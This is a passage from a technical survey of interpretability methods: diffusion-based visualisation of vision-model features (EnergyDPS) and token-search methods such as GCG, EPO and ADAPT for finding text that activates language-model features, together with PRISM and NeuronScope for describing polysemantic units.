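The gradient passes back through both the vision model and the denoising network, and $\zeta_i$ sets the size of the nudge. The method scores the estimate rather than $x_i$ because the vision model learned from photographs, and its response to a nearly random $x_i$ would be unreliable. The method needs no further training, so a researcher can switch to another feature by changing $s$.

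### Why the result is approximate

Zhou and colleagues prove that a diffusion model can sample exactly from the tilted distribution if each step includes the right correction. EnergyDPS does not compute that correction. Many clean images could lie behind one noisy image $x_i$, and the exact rule would score each of them and then average:

$$\text{exact: } \nabla_{x_i}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_i\big] \qquad\quad \text{EnergyDPS: } \nabla_{x_i}\,\beta\, s\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_i]\big)$$

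EnergyDPS averages the possible images first and scores the average, because $\hat{x}_0$ is an estimate of that average.

The order matters when the possible images differ. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a cat or a car, and a unit has activation 1 on either. With $e^\beta = 9$, the exact rule gives this noisy image a value of $\log 9$, about 2.2, the same as one that will certainly become a cat. EnergyDPS instead evaluates the unit on the average of the possible images, which is a blurred overlay of a cat and a car. If the unit's activation on that overlay is 0, EnergyDPS gives the noisy image a value of 0 and pushes the sample away from it, which the exact rule would not do.

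*Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) notes that the DPS shortcut is exact only when the quantity being averaged is an affine function of the clean image. For EnergyDPS that quantity is $e^{\beta s(x)}$, which will almost never be affine for a unit deep inside a network. In a simple example with two classes, *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) shows that the shortcut overestimates class probabilities above one half and underestimates those below.

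A perfect substitute may not be practical. According to *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (2026), this kind of sampling is computationally intractable in the worst case, even with a perfect denoising network. Another approach trains a second network to predict the correction, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this requires a separate network for every feature and every value of $\beta$.

*Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that DPS behaves more like a search for the single most probable image than like a sampler, which would explain why DPS images tend to lack variety. This would be awkward for EnergyDPS, because Zhou and colleagues criticise activation maximisation for the same lack of variety. They don't report how varied the EnergyDPS images for a single feature are.

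*DAISI* (2025), a paper on combining models with measurements, notes that the shortcut still works well in many restoration problems. A damaged photograph usually rules out most possible images, so the remaining ones are similar and their average is a reasonable stand-in. But a feature's activation narrows down the possibilities much less, so the shortcut may work less well here.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a toy distribution of points on a plane, where they could compute the denoising direction exactly. At each of three target activations, its samples stayed closer to the original distribution than top-activating examples or the results of optimisation with a penalty. The optimisation method was unlikely to do well in this test because its penalty favoured points higher up the plane, regardless of how common they were.

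### The test on DINOv3

The main experiment used a large convolutional version of DINOv3. Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder, a variant of the SAE, on one of its intermediate layers, using a million ImageNet images. The transcoder takes in neighbouring positions when it encodes each position in the image, whereas an ordinary SAE encodes each position separately. It keeps the 64 strongest features at each position, and they trained it until it reproduced 85% of the variation in the layer's activations.

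Each feature has an activation at all 256 positions of a 16 by 16 grid, which Zhou and colleagues reduce to a single number:

$$s(x) = 0.3 \times \text{highest activation} + 0.7 \times \text{average positive activation}$$

They report that this gave more stable results than the highest activation alone. The formula also favours images in which the feature covers a large area, even if it normally detects one small object. A feature with an activation of 16 everywhere scores 16, but a feature active at only one position would need an activation of about 53 there to score the same.

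Zhou and colleagues compared MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS on 100 features, chosen at random from those with high activations. They tuned each method to activate a feature about as strongly as the feature's top four ImageNet photographs do, then compared the clarity of the images using two automatic measures of image quality, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Higher scores are better on both. The last row shows EnergyDPS with a generator trained only on photographs of faces.

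| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS, faces only | not reported | 0.479 | 6.74 |

DiffExplainer's soft prompts activated these features strongly, with an average activation only about 5% below that of EnergyDPS. On feature 9863, which seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DiffExplainer had the highest activation of the three methods, at 16.53. But people found its images hard to interpret.

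DEXTER's hard prompts reached an activation of at most 1.4 on feature 9863, compared with about 15 for the other methods. Zhou and colleagues describe the search as unstable and say it often failed, but they give a figure only for this feature. They attribute the failure to the limits of real words. This explanation is odd because they summarise the feature as "wing-like", and a hard prompt could contain the word "wing". Either the summary misses what the feature detects, or DEXTER's search failed to find a suitable prompt. Measuring the feature's activation on pictures generated from "a picture of a wing" would be an easy first check.

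### What the ratings measure

Four people and two AI models rated the images without knowing which method had made them. For each feature and method, they saw four images in a grid, described what the images had in common, and rated the clarity of the shared concept from 1 to 4.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
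| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but by widely different margins. Person 1 put it only 0.13 points ahead of MACO, while person 3 put it 2.55 points ahead and gave almost every MACO grid the lowest possible rating. Zhou and colleagues highlight human averages of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, which match the averages for the first three people only. Including the fourth person changes them to 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, so EnergyDPS still leads but MACO moves ahead of DiffExplainer.

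The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. The variance of the descriptions, measured with CLIP and weighted by the clarity ratings, was 0.251, compared with 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.292 for MACO.

An image can be clear without accurately showing what a feature responds to. Raters were not asked to predict how strongly a feature would respond to a new photograph. They also did not see the top four ImageNet photographs for each feature, so the study can't show whether EnergyDPS improves on looking at those photographs.

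The automatic scores are even weaker evidence, because they measure picture quality regardless of the feature. The generator trained only on faces is unlikely to be good at explaining features that respond to mesh, candles or tennis, yet it scored higher than MACO and DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP and almost the same as DiffExplainer on NRQM. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the scores fell when they switched to this generator, and conclude that a narrow generator can distort explanations. But the scores it still achieved suggest that much of EnergyDPS's lead comes from using a generator that makes realistic pictures.

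DiffExplainer also used a different generator, Stable Diffusion, which can produce a much wider range of images than the ImageNet model in EnergyDPS. Zhou and colleagues argue that this favoured DiffExplainer, because generators with text guidance usually produce better images. But the transcoder learned its features from ImageNet, and the target activations came from ImageNet photographs, so EnergyDPS also had an advantage in using a generator trained on ImageNet.

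Removing the prompt does not seem to be enough to make images readable, since MACO has no prompt and its ratings were about as low as DiffExplainer's. A researcher could isolate the prompt's effect by steering Stable Diffusion directly and comparing the results with those of a soft prompt in the same generator.

DiffExplainer's images may also have a problem beyond readability. When Zhou and colleagues looked through the images, they found that DiffExplainer's often showed different subjects from the top photographs, while those from MACO and EnergyDPS stayed closer to them. If the features respond to what the photographs show, DiffExplainer found other ways to activate them, perhaps through patterns that have little to do with the visible subject. It might instead have found subjects that the features do respond to but that are rare in ImageNet. Testing the features on new photographs of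 the subjects in DiffExplainer's images could distinguish these possibilities.

In an earlier layer, EnergyDPS led clearly on both automatic scores, NRQM and QualiCLIP. In a later layer, it led on NRQM but was nearly level with MACO on QualiCLIP (0.428 versus 0.427).

### Lower activations and single neurons

Steering can produce images at any chosen activation, not just the maximum. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues found that images with lower activations showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest images would call the feature a tennis-ball detector and miss its response to the court. This single example shows a practical advantage over methods that return only a maximum. The main comparison did not use this advantage because it matched every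 method to the features' strongest photographs.

EnergyDPS was less successful on individual neurons. For one neuron, the top photographs showed unrelated things, and MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS each produced very different images, many of them little more than texture. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 random neurons and 100 random transcoder features, and GPT-5.4 rated the results. The average rating was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features. Images for 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features passed a threshold of 2.5.

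They take this as a sign of superposition, which is plausible, but the test can't distinguish a neuron with several clear meanings from one that the method failed to explain. GPT-5.4 rated how clearly four images shared a concept. If EnergyDPS generated two excellent cats and two excellent cars for the cat-and-car unit, the grid should get a low rating, even though it showed both meanings.

DiG-IN's neuron images look more consistent, partly because the method starts every image for a neuron from the same object name. The neurons it visualised were also in the last layer of a classifier, where units tend to correspond to recognisable things.

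### What a natural-image prior costs

EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on an H100 GPU and used about 14.6 gigabytes of memory. MACO took 48 seconds and used 7.8 gigabytes, and DiffExplainer took 217 seconds and used 26.5 gigabytes. At four images per feature, EnergyDPS would need almost 11 hours for 100 features.

Zhou and colleagues list a search through ImageNet as by far the slowest option, at 4,252 seconds, but they count the whole search toward a single feature. One pass through the dataset could record the top photographs for every feature, which would reduce the time to about 43 seconds per feature for 100 features. Searching photographs is therefore likely to be faster when a researcher wants to explain many features.

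Steering also moves the images far from the generator's usual output. For feature 81, which seems to respond to heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues compared sets of 2,000 images using a standard measure of how much two image collections differ. Two unguided sets differed by 0.32. Guided and unguided sets differed by 29.7 when the guided images had an average activation of 6.17, and by 64.66 when the average was 16.17, about the level used in the main comparison. Some of this change is necessary, because the feature is almost inactive on ordinary images. The measure can't show how much of the rest comes from heart shapes and how much from artefacts of the steering.

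The generator's bias toward natural images can also hide what a unit responds to, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If fine-grained noise makes a classifier label a school bus an ostrich, some units inside it must respond to that noise. A generator trained on photographs will rarely produce such noise, so its images could suggest that these units respond only to ordinary things. This omission may be acceptable to a researcher studying how the network processes photographs, but it is serious for one studying how the network could be fooled.

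## Searching for text that activates features in language models

To explain a unit in a language model, a researcher has to search for text that activates it. The search needs no image generator, so the prompt it finds is the input that activates the unit. But text is harder to search than images, and experiments since 2023 show that searches often find prompts that activate the unit much less than the best prompt would.

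### Why gradient ascent doesn't lead to words

Since gradient ascent can't step from one token to another, one can instead optimise an embedding, as with a soft prompt, and then look up the nearest real word. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, 2023) measured how much activation this loses in BERT, the language model that DEXTER uses to choose its words. For each of 924 neurons, they optimised a single input vector and also tried every item in BERT's vocabulary as a one-word input. The average activation was 42.5 for the optimised vectors and 1.3 for the best real words.

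The optimised vectors were not close to any word. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word averaged 0.12, compared with 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. They also accept that the vectors they optimised may be noise, like the images an unconstrained search finds. A test with one-word inputs also can't show whether a neuron responds to a phrase. The method did better on groups of neurons. When they optimised a vector for the 250 neurons that a given word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, that word was the nearest to the vector 67% of the time.

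Another option is the Gumbel-softmax, which lets DEXTER pick real words while still using a gradient. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) used it on a small model to find inputs that activated neurons more than anything in a large collection of text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that attempts to do the same with BERT failed. They and most later researchers have instead kept a prompt of real tokens and changed one token at a time.

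### Estimating the effect of a swap

A prompt of ten tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 500,000 single swaps, which is too many to test at every step. The gradient can narrow them down. The software writes the token at each position $t$ as a one-hot vector $x_t$, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token in the prompt is 1 and the rest are 0. The model's activation $s$ has a gradient for every entry, including those of absent tokens. The estimated effect of replacing token $v$ with token $w$ is

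$$\Delta s \approx \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{t,w}} - \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{t,v}}$$

*HotFlip* (2017) used this kind of estimate to find small changes that make a text classifier fail. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the estimate is fast because a single backward pass through the model covers every swap, while exact values would require a separate forward pass for each.

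The estimate assumes that the activation changes at a constant rate between the old token's embedding and the new one's. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that such an approximation is most accurate for nearby points. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, the current token was at 0, and the activation at $e$ was $e - e^2/4$. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated gain is 1 for a token at 1 and 4 for a token at 4. The true gains are 0.75 and 0, so the search would rank the token at 4 first even though switching to it would not increase the activation.

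### Two basic searches: GCG and BEAST

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, uses these estimates only to draw up a shortlist:

1. It starts from a prompt, often of random tokens, and estimates the effect of every swap.
2. It makes a batch of new prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the best-ranked candidates for that position.
3. It runs the model on each new prompt and measures the true activation.
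4. It keeps the best prompt and repeats the process.

BEAST, from 2024, is a form of beam search that needs no gradient. It keeps a set of promising prompts, extends each one with several alternative next tokens, and keeps the prompts with the highest scores. The new tokens come from the language model under study, which predicts what is likely to come next. This makes the search fast, because one forward pass both scores a prompt and predicts tokens that could extend it. However, BEAST is unlikely to try a token to which the model gives a low probability.

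Adding tokens only at the end causes another problem when the score is the feature's activation at the last token. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires only on the token "foo". Each new token has to be "foo" to score well, so the search ends up with "foo foo foo". A better prompt might have different words before a single "foo" at the end, but BEAST can't change earlier tokens.

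### EPO: trading activation for fluency

GCG usually produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to find more natural text by adding a fluency term to the activation:

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = s(\mathbf{t}) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each of the prompt's $n$ tokens, based on the tokens before it. The average of $-\log p$ is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is lower for more predictable text. Twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 40 for each token. The fluency term favors predictable text, much as a natural-image prior favors natural-looking images.

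The best weight $\lambda$ varies from unit to unit, so EPO tries several at once. In the main experiments, it kept eight prompts, each with a different weight between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it made 32 variants of every prompt using GCG-style swaps, then chose the best of all 256 for each weight. Every 30 rounds, it discarded all but one prompt and rebuilt the set to escape local optima. The resulting prompts range from fluent ones with modest activations to strange ones with high activations.

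Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B in detail. It responds strongly to phrases that introduce an example, as in these prompts found by EPO:

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example," | 10.16 | 8.16 |

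The search also found that the neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which a researcher would otherwise have to scan a great deal of text to discover. But the result depended heavily on the random starting point. Across 60 runs, the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated prompts can activate this neuron up to about 5, and its link with examples is clear only above that level, so a researcher who ran the search once and got 2.4 would have had no reason to suspect the link.

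At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's prompts raised this neuron's activation 1 to 1.5 higher than the top examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile did. Thompson and colleagues also searched for text that matched random directions, 50 in each of seven layers. But when they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, EPO did slightly worse than a scan of 100 million tokens. Random directions may not correspond to any feature, but the result suggests that much of EPO's gain comes from text that people would rarely write.

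### ContextBench: a test that requires fluent text

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests searches of this kind on 205 SAE features from two language models. The features were picked by hand to vary in how many words they respond to, from one to many, and in how much text they respond to, from a single token to a whole passage.

They also proposed two extensions of EPO. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o periodically receives the current prompts and writes new ones based on them. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, along with a few others chosen at random, and has a second language model rewrite the rest. Both can change several tokens at once. A search that swaps one token at a time may never get from one two-token word to another, because changing only one of the tokens can produce nonsense.

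Graham and colleagues report results for 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their main comparison used only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92.4% of the features they could compare. EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO on 60%, and EPO-Assist beat it on 57%.

EPO's large advantage over GCG is partly due to how the two methods were compared. Nothing in GCG keeps its prompts within the fluency range required to qualify, and for about a fifth of the features it produced no qualifying prompt. GCG also worked on one prompt at a time, while EPO worked on eight.

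On average, EPO's prompts activated the features 3.1 times as strongly as the best dataset example. GPT-4o's prompts averaged 0.45 times, although it received a published description of each feature and the top dataset examples. The descriptions may have been wrong, or activation may depend on details a description leaves out.

In one case, the description clearly misled GPT-4o about a feature that mostly responds to the number "1", while the EPO-based searches found inputs that activated it strongly. For another feature, the top dataset examples mentioned recent celebrities, but the searches found that famous people from the past activated it even more, which showed that the original explanation was too narrow.

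### ADAPT and the test on 486 features

ADAPT, which Cardoso and colleagues published in February 2026, combines beam search with token swaps. It first runs several separate beam searches, which can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end. It then improves the best prompts by swapping tokens, using the gradient for about half the rounds and the language model's predictions for the rest. ADAPT keeps prompts from different beam searches in separate groups so that near-copies of one early success can't fill the whole set. Its fluency penalty starts small and grows during the search.

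Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They divided each prompt's activation by that of the feature's best dataset example, so a ratio above 1 means the prompt activated the feature more strongly than that example did. The table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column.

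| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | – |
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |

ADAPT had or tied for the highest average ratio in all six layers. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different features, which helps explain why combining them works well.

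The comparison puts EPO at a disadvantage relative to the other methods. GCG's score is the best of six independent runs. EPO also kept six prompts, but they could all descend from the same one, and it optimized them partly for fluency, which this test did not score. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding what activates a feature, the chance that at least one of six independent runs finds it is $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88%. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that EPO is closer to a single GCG run, and say that its low score does not undermine the overall approach.

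This also helps explain why EPO easily beat GCG in ContextBench but lost to it in the ADAPT test. ContextBench excluded text that was too strange and gave EPO more prompts to work with, while the ADAPT test ignored fluency and gave GCG six separate attempts. Neither result shows which method would win with equal resources and the same goal.

Searching took about 80 seconds per feature on one GPU, so covering all 16,384 features in one of these SAEs would take about 15 days. As with images, a dataset scan is therefore the better choice for explaining many features.

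### Why the searches get stuck

Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts which swaps will help. For 50 features, they revisited GCG's best and worst runs and generated new swaps at points along them. Half of the swaps came from GCG's procedure, with a shortlist of the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, and half came from the language model's predictions.

Within GCG's shortlist, a token swap ranked near the bottom was about as likely to raise the activation as one ranked near the top. However, the top ranks had a disproportionate share of the largest gains, so the gradient is occasionally useful for finding an excellent swap.

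The shortlist can still be useful even if helpful tokens are spread evenly within it. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the helpful ones had good ranks. But many of the helpful swaps the language model proposed had very poor ranks. The tokens in the lowest ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting, which GCG would almost never have tried.

The result of a search depends on the path it takes as well as its starting point. A second experiment ran GCG three times from the same prompt on each of 50 features, chosen to include many hard ones. The median gap between the best and worst results was 20% of the feature's highest activation on the dataset. Starting from text written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

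Erhan and colleagues found the opposite with small image networks in 2009, where most of their random starts led to roughly the same pattern. With text, separate runs may not agree, so a single run that finds only low activation is weak evidence that nothing activates the feature more.

Search is also hard for a simpler reason when a feature responds to only one rare token, because a prompt that is nearly right may score no better than a random one. If the gradient doesn't help either, the search can find the token only by chance. Drawing 10,000 tokens at random, with replacement, from a vocabulary of 50,000 would find it only about 18% of the time. A dataset scan avoids this problem if the token appears somewhere in the dataset.

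### Does fluent text explain a feature better?

A fluency penalty is a proxy objective. Thompson and colleagues argue that a search needs one because fluent text is a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so maximising activation alone will produce gibberish. They want people to be able to interpret the feature, and they found the prompts easier to understand when they used a larger language model to measure fluency. They also think using several penalty strengths helps the search avoid getting stuck.

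Graham and colleagues add that fluent prompts are more likely to occur when people use the model, and that they reveal more about its mechanisms. To support using cross-entropy as a measure of fluency, they had five people rate 80 sentences, and the ratings followed cross-entropy closely (a rank correlation of 0.94). But the sentences came from a story-completion task, and the raters judged how natural they sounded, not whether they showed what a feature responds to.

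Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty helps the search or the reader. To test the search, they ran GCG with penalties of four strengths on the set of 50 features, which included many hard ones. Stronger penalties lowered the activation across the whole set, so they found no sign that fluency helps the search escape dead ends.

Three raters scored prompts that GCG, GCG with a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, and ADAPT had produced for 60 features. The raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top dataset examples, but did not know which method had produced each prompt. They scored each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). The penalty made no significant difference to GCG's scores, but ADAPT scored significantly higher than GCG.

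Activation was a better guide to clarity. Among the GCG prompts, those with higher activation relative to the best dataset example tended to get higher ratings ($r = 0.645$). The large majority of prompts that beat the best dataset example were clear, even without any reward for fluency. This may be because SAE features overlap, so text that mainly activates a neighbouring feature can also activate the target weakly, but is less likely to activate it strongly.

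The study has several weaknesses. One of the three raters was an author of the paper, and the authors wrote the explanations. Ten of the 60 features were included because a search had already beaten the best dataset example on them, and adding extreme cases tends to raise a correlation. The raters also tested only one penalty strength, a weight of 1, which may have little effect on a feature whose activation can rise by dozens of points. Cardoso and colleagues don't report how much more fluent the penalty made the text.

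A more basic limitation is that the raters knew the answer before they saw the prompts. Recognising a known pattern in a string of odd tokens is easier than working out an unknown one, and fluent text might help more with the harder task. Prompts also scored higher when they agreed with the dataset examples, so a prompt that revealed a second meaning missing from those examples would probably have received a low score.

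How a search uses the penalty may also matter. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of recovering a question from a language model's answer. GCG with a fluency term, starting from random tokens, produced text that was noticeably less fluent than real questions. Their method starts from a plausible question and makes random edits, accepting or rejecting each according to how probable the question and answer are together. It produced the most fluent questions of the methods they compared, although the model's confidence in the answer was slightly lower than with the real questions. A similar method for SAE features would be a fairer test of fluency.

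A prompt can be fluent and still be wrong. Nando Tezoh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fluency term led to readable prompts that bore little resemblance to the original question. Pushing cross-entropy too low also produces atypical text, just as the most probable image is atypical. Graham and colleagues note that very low values often come from repeating the same word, which is predictable but unlike ordinary writing.

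Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, found a similar conflict when they used EPO to steer models away from behaviors such as flattering the user. The prompts with the strongest effect were often fragmented, incoherent or in several languages. They therefore treat cross-entropy as a measure of how close a prompt is to the model's training data, not of how readable it is.

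The strongest reason to search for fluent text is to learn which realistic inputs will activate a feature, since a string of fragments doesn't show this. There is little evidence so far that fluency makes explanations clearer. The ADAPT experiments suggest that a researcher with limited time should first try to raise the activation.

### Activating two features at once

A search can also look for text that activates two features together, which may be too rare to appear in any dataset. Adding the two activations is a poor objective, because the search can succeed by raising one and ignoring the other. Cardoso and colleagues instead used a formula that favours balance:

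$$\big(s_1^{0.1} + s_2^{0.1}\big)^{10}$$

Pairs of activations with the same sum can get very different scores. The pair (10, 0) scores 10, (9, 1) scores about 3,260, and (5, 5) scores 5,120.

One feature responds to text about the Marvel superhero films and another to text about magnets. The optimised prompt for the pair included the words "Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Tony Stark is a character in the films, so the two words "Stark magnet" covered both subjects. Another prompt, optimised for the Marvel feature and one that responds to words such as "bit" and "little", ended with "Avengers is bits".

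Not every pair worked. Two features may be impossible to activate strongly at the same position if each responds to a different single token. Cardoso and colleagues describe this as a brief experiment and show three successful pairs, but they don't say how many they tried. The prompts are also much easier to understand for readers who already know the features. Other readers could easily take "Stark magnet" for a product name and conclude that a single feature responds to product launches.

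## Units that respond to several things: PRISM and sparse autoencoders

The inputs that most activate a unit can suggest that it has one clear meaning when it has several or none. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by collecting the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. The top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to share a theme within each source, but the theme differed between Quora questions, Wikipedia and books. Someone who looked at only one source could have described the neuron confidently and been wrong. The same illusion arises with directions that combine several neurons.

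Part of the explanation is that each collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. BERT also tends to give similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and share a theme. For example, if questions about programming form a tight group at the edge of one collection, any direction that points roughly towards that group will have programming questions as its top examples, even if the network doesn't use that direction. People also sometimes see a pattern in sentences that have little in common.

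A shared theme among the top examples is weak evidence that a unit has one meaning. Different themes in different datasets are also weak evidence that it has several, because a direction that the network does not use could produce the same result. A researcher who suspects several meanings can describe each one separately, split the unit, or replace it with narrower units.

### PRISM: five descriptions for each unit

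PRISM, a method from Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, keeps the unit and gives it five descriptions:

1. The software runs a large collection of web text through the language model in excerpts of 512 tokens and records the unit's average activation on each excerpt. It then takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of activations.
2. A second model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into five clusters.
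3. For each cluster, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, with the most active words in brackets, and writes a short description of what they share.
4. To test a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it. The software compares the unit's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 randomly chosen texts.

The main score, the AUC, is the proportion of comparisons in which the text written to fit the description has the higher activation. If $c_j$ is the activation on the $j$th of these texts and $r_i$ the activation on the $i$th random text, then

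$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{10 \times 1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[c_j > r_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A useless description should score about 0.5. PRISM also measures how similar the five descriptions are to one another, and treats low similarity as a sign of a polysemantic unit.

Sampling across the top 1% is better than looking at a handful of top examples. If the nine strongest images for the cat-and-car unit all showed cars, a sample of 1,000 images from the top 1% would be much more likely to include cats.

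The clustering is less convincing because it groups excerpts by overall content and ignores which words activated the unit. If a neuron responded only to the word "not", its excerpts might still fall into clusters about sport, cooking and politics. Gemini's input includes the bracketed words, so it could identify "not" as common to all the excerpts, but it describes each cluster separately and may mention the subject instead.

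This could affect Kopf and colleagues' main example, a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having one meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and words such as "a" before a noun. A single blog post about a holiday would probably contain all three, so the descriptions may describe similar texts more than separate causes of activation.

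### How accurate the descriptions are

Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with two methods that produce one description per unit. They used GPT-Explain for the GPT-2 XL neurons and Output-Centric for the other units. Each row of the table covers about 60 units, and the scores are average AUCs. Gemma Scope is a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Single description |
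|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best of PRISM's five descriptions, which gives PRISM five attempts against GPT-Explain's one. In their own control experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons, and the best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's single description. PRISM's 0.85 is well above that, so its best descriptions contain information about the neurons. But a fair comparison would have given GPT-Explain five attempts too.

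On the stricter measure, the average of the five scores, PRISM was no more accurate than the single descriptions. Equal accuracy would still be progress if the five descriptions covered five real meanings, but the AUC can't show whether they do because it tests each description alone. Five rewordings of one good description would score as well as five good descriptions of different meanings.

PRISM had no clear advantage on SAE features, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE features. The measurement may partly explain this result. PRISM averages a feature's activation over a whole text, while an SAE feature may be active on only a few words. The formula also counts ties as losses, so a description loses if the feature is inactive on both texts, which might explain why the average for Gemma Scope fell below 0.5.

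The five descriptions of a unit can also be similar but inaccurate. Of the four groups, Gemma Scope features had the most similar descriptions, which PRISM treats as a sign of a single meaning, but those descriptions had the lowest AUC. For the Llama neurons, descriptions of the same neuron were often hardly more similar than descriptions of different neurons. These neurons may have many meanings, or the descriptions may be poor.

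Another experiment on GPT-2 XL varied the range of activations from which excerpts were sampled. Sampling from the top quarter worked as well as sampling from the top 1%, with the best of five again averaging 0.85. Sampling from the lowest quarter reduced this to 0.69, close to the result for the wrong neurons' descriptions. A researcher could therefore sample much more widely than PRISM normally does, which might reveal meanings that activate a unit less strongly.

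The human evidence is slight. Without seeing Gemini's descriptions, one co-author labelled the clusters for six units and rated how varied they were. The ratings correlated highly with PRISM's similarity scores. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM can miss patterns that are rare in its text collection or hard to put into words.

### NeuronScope: revising descriptions after testing them

PRISM tests its descriptions but doesn't use the results to improve them. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds that step. It also groups explanations, whereas PRISM groups texts.

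NeuronScope has GPT-4o write broad explanations of the texts that most activate a neuron. A second prompt has GPT-4o split these into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". The software groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then receives each kept condition with its score and writes eight alternatives, and the software keeps the best. This repeats for up to five rounds.

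To score an explanation, NeuronScope has another language model use it to predict the neuron's activations on text that was not used to write the explanation. NeuronScope then computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This test is more demanding than PRISM's in one respect, since a good explanation has to help the model predict where the neuron is inactive as well as where it is active.

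Liu and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three language models. The revisions raised the average correlation in all 12 layers, by between 0.05 and 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. If the scores come from the same texts that the system used to choose among up to 40 explanations, some of the gain may come from picking explanations that happened to fit those texts.

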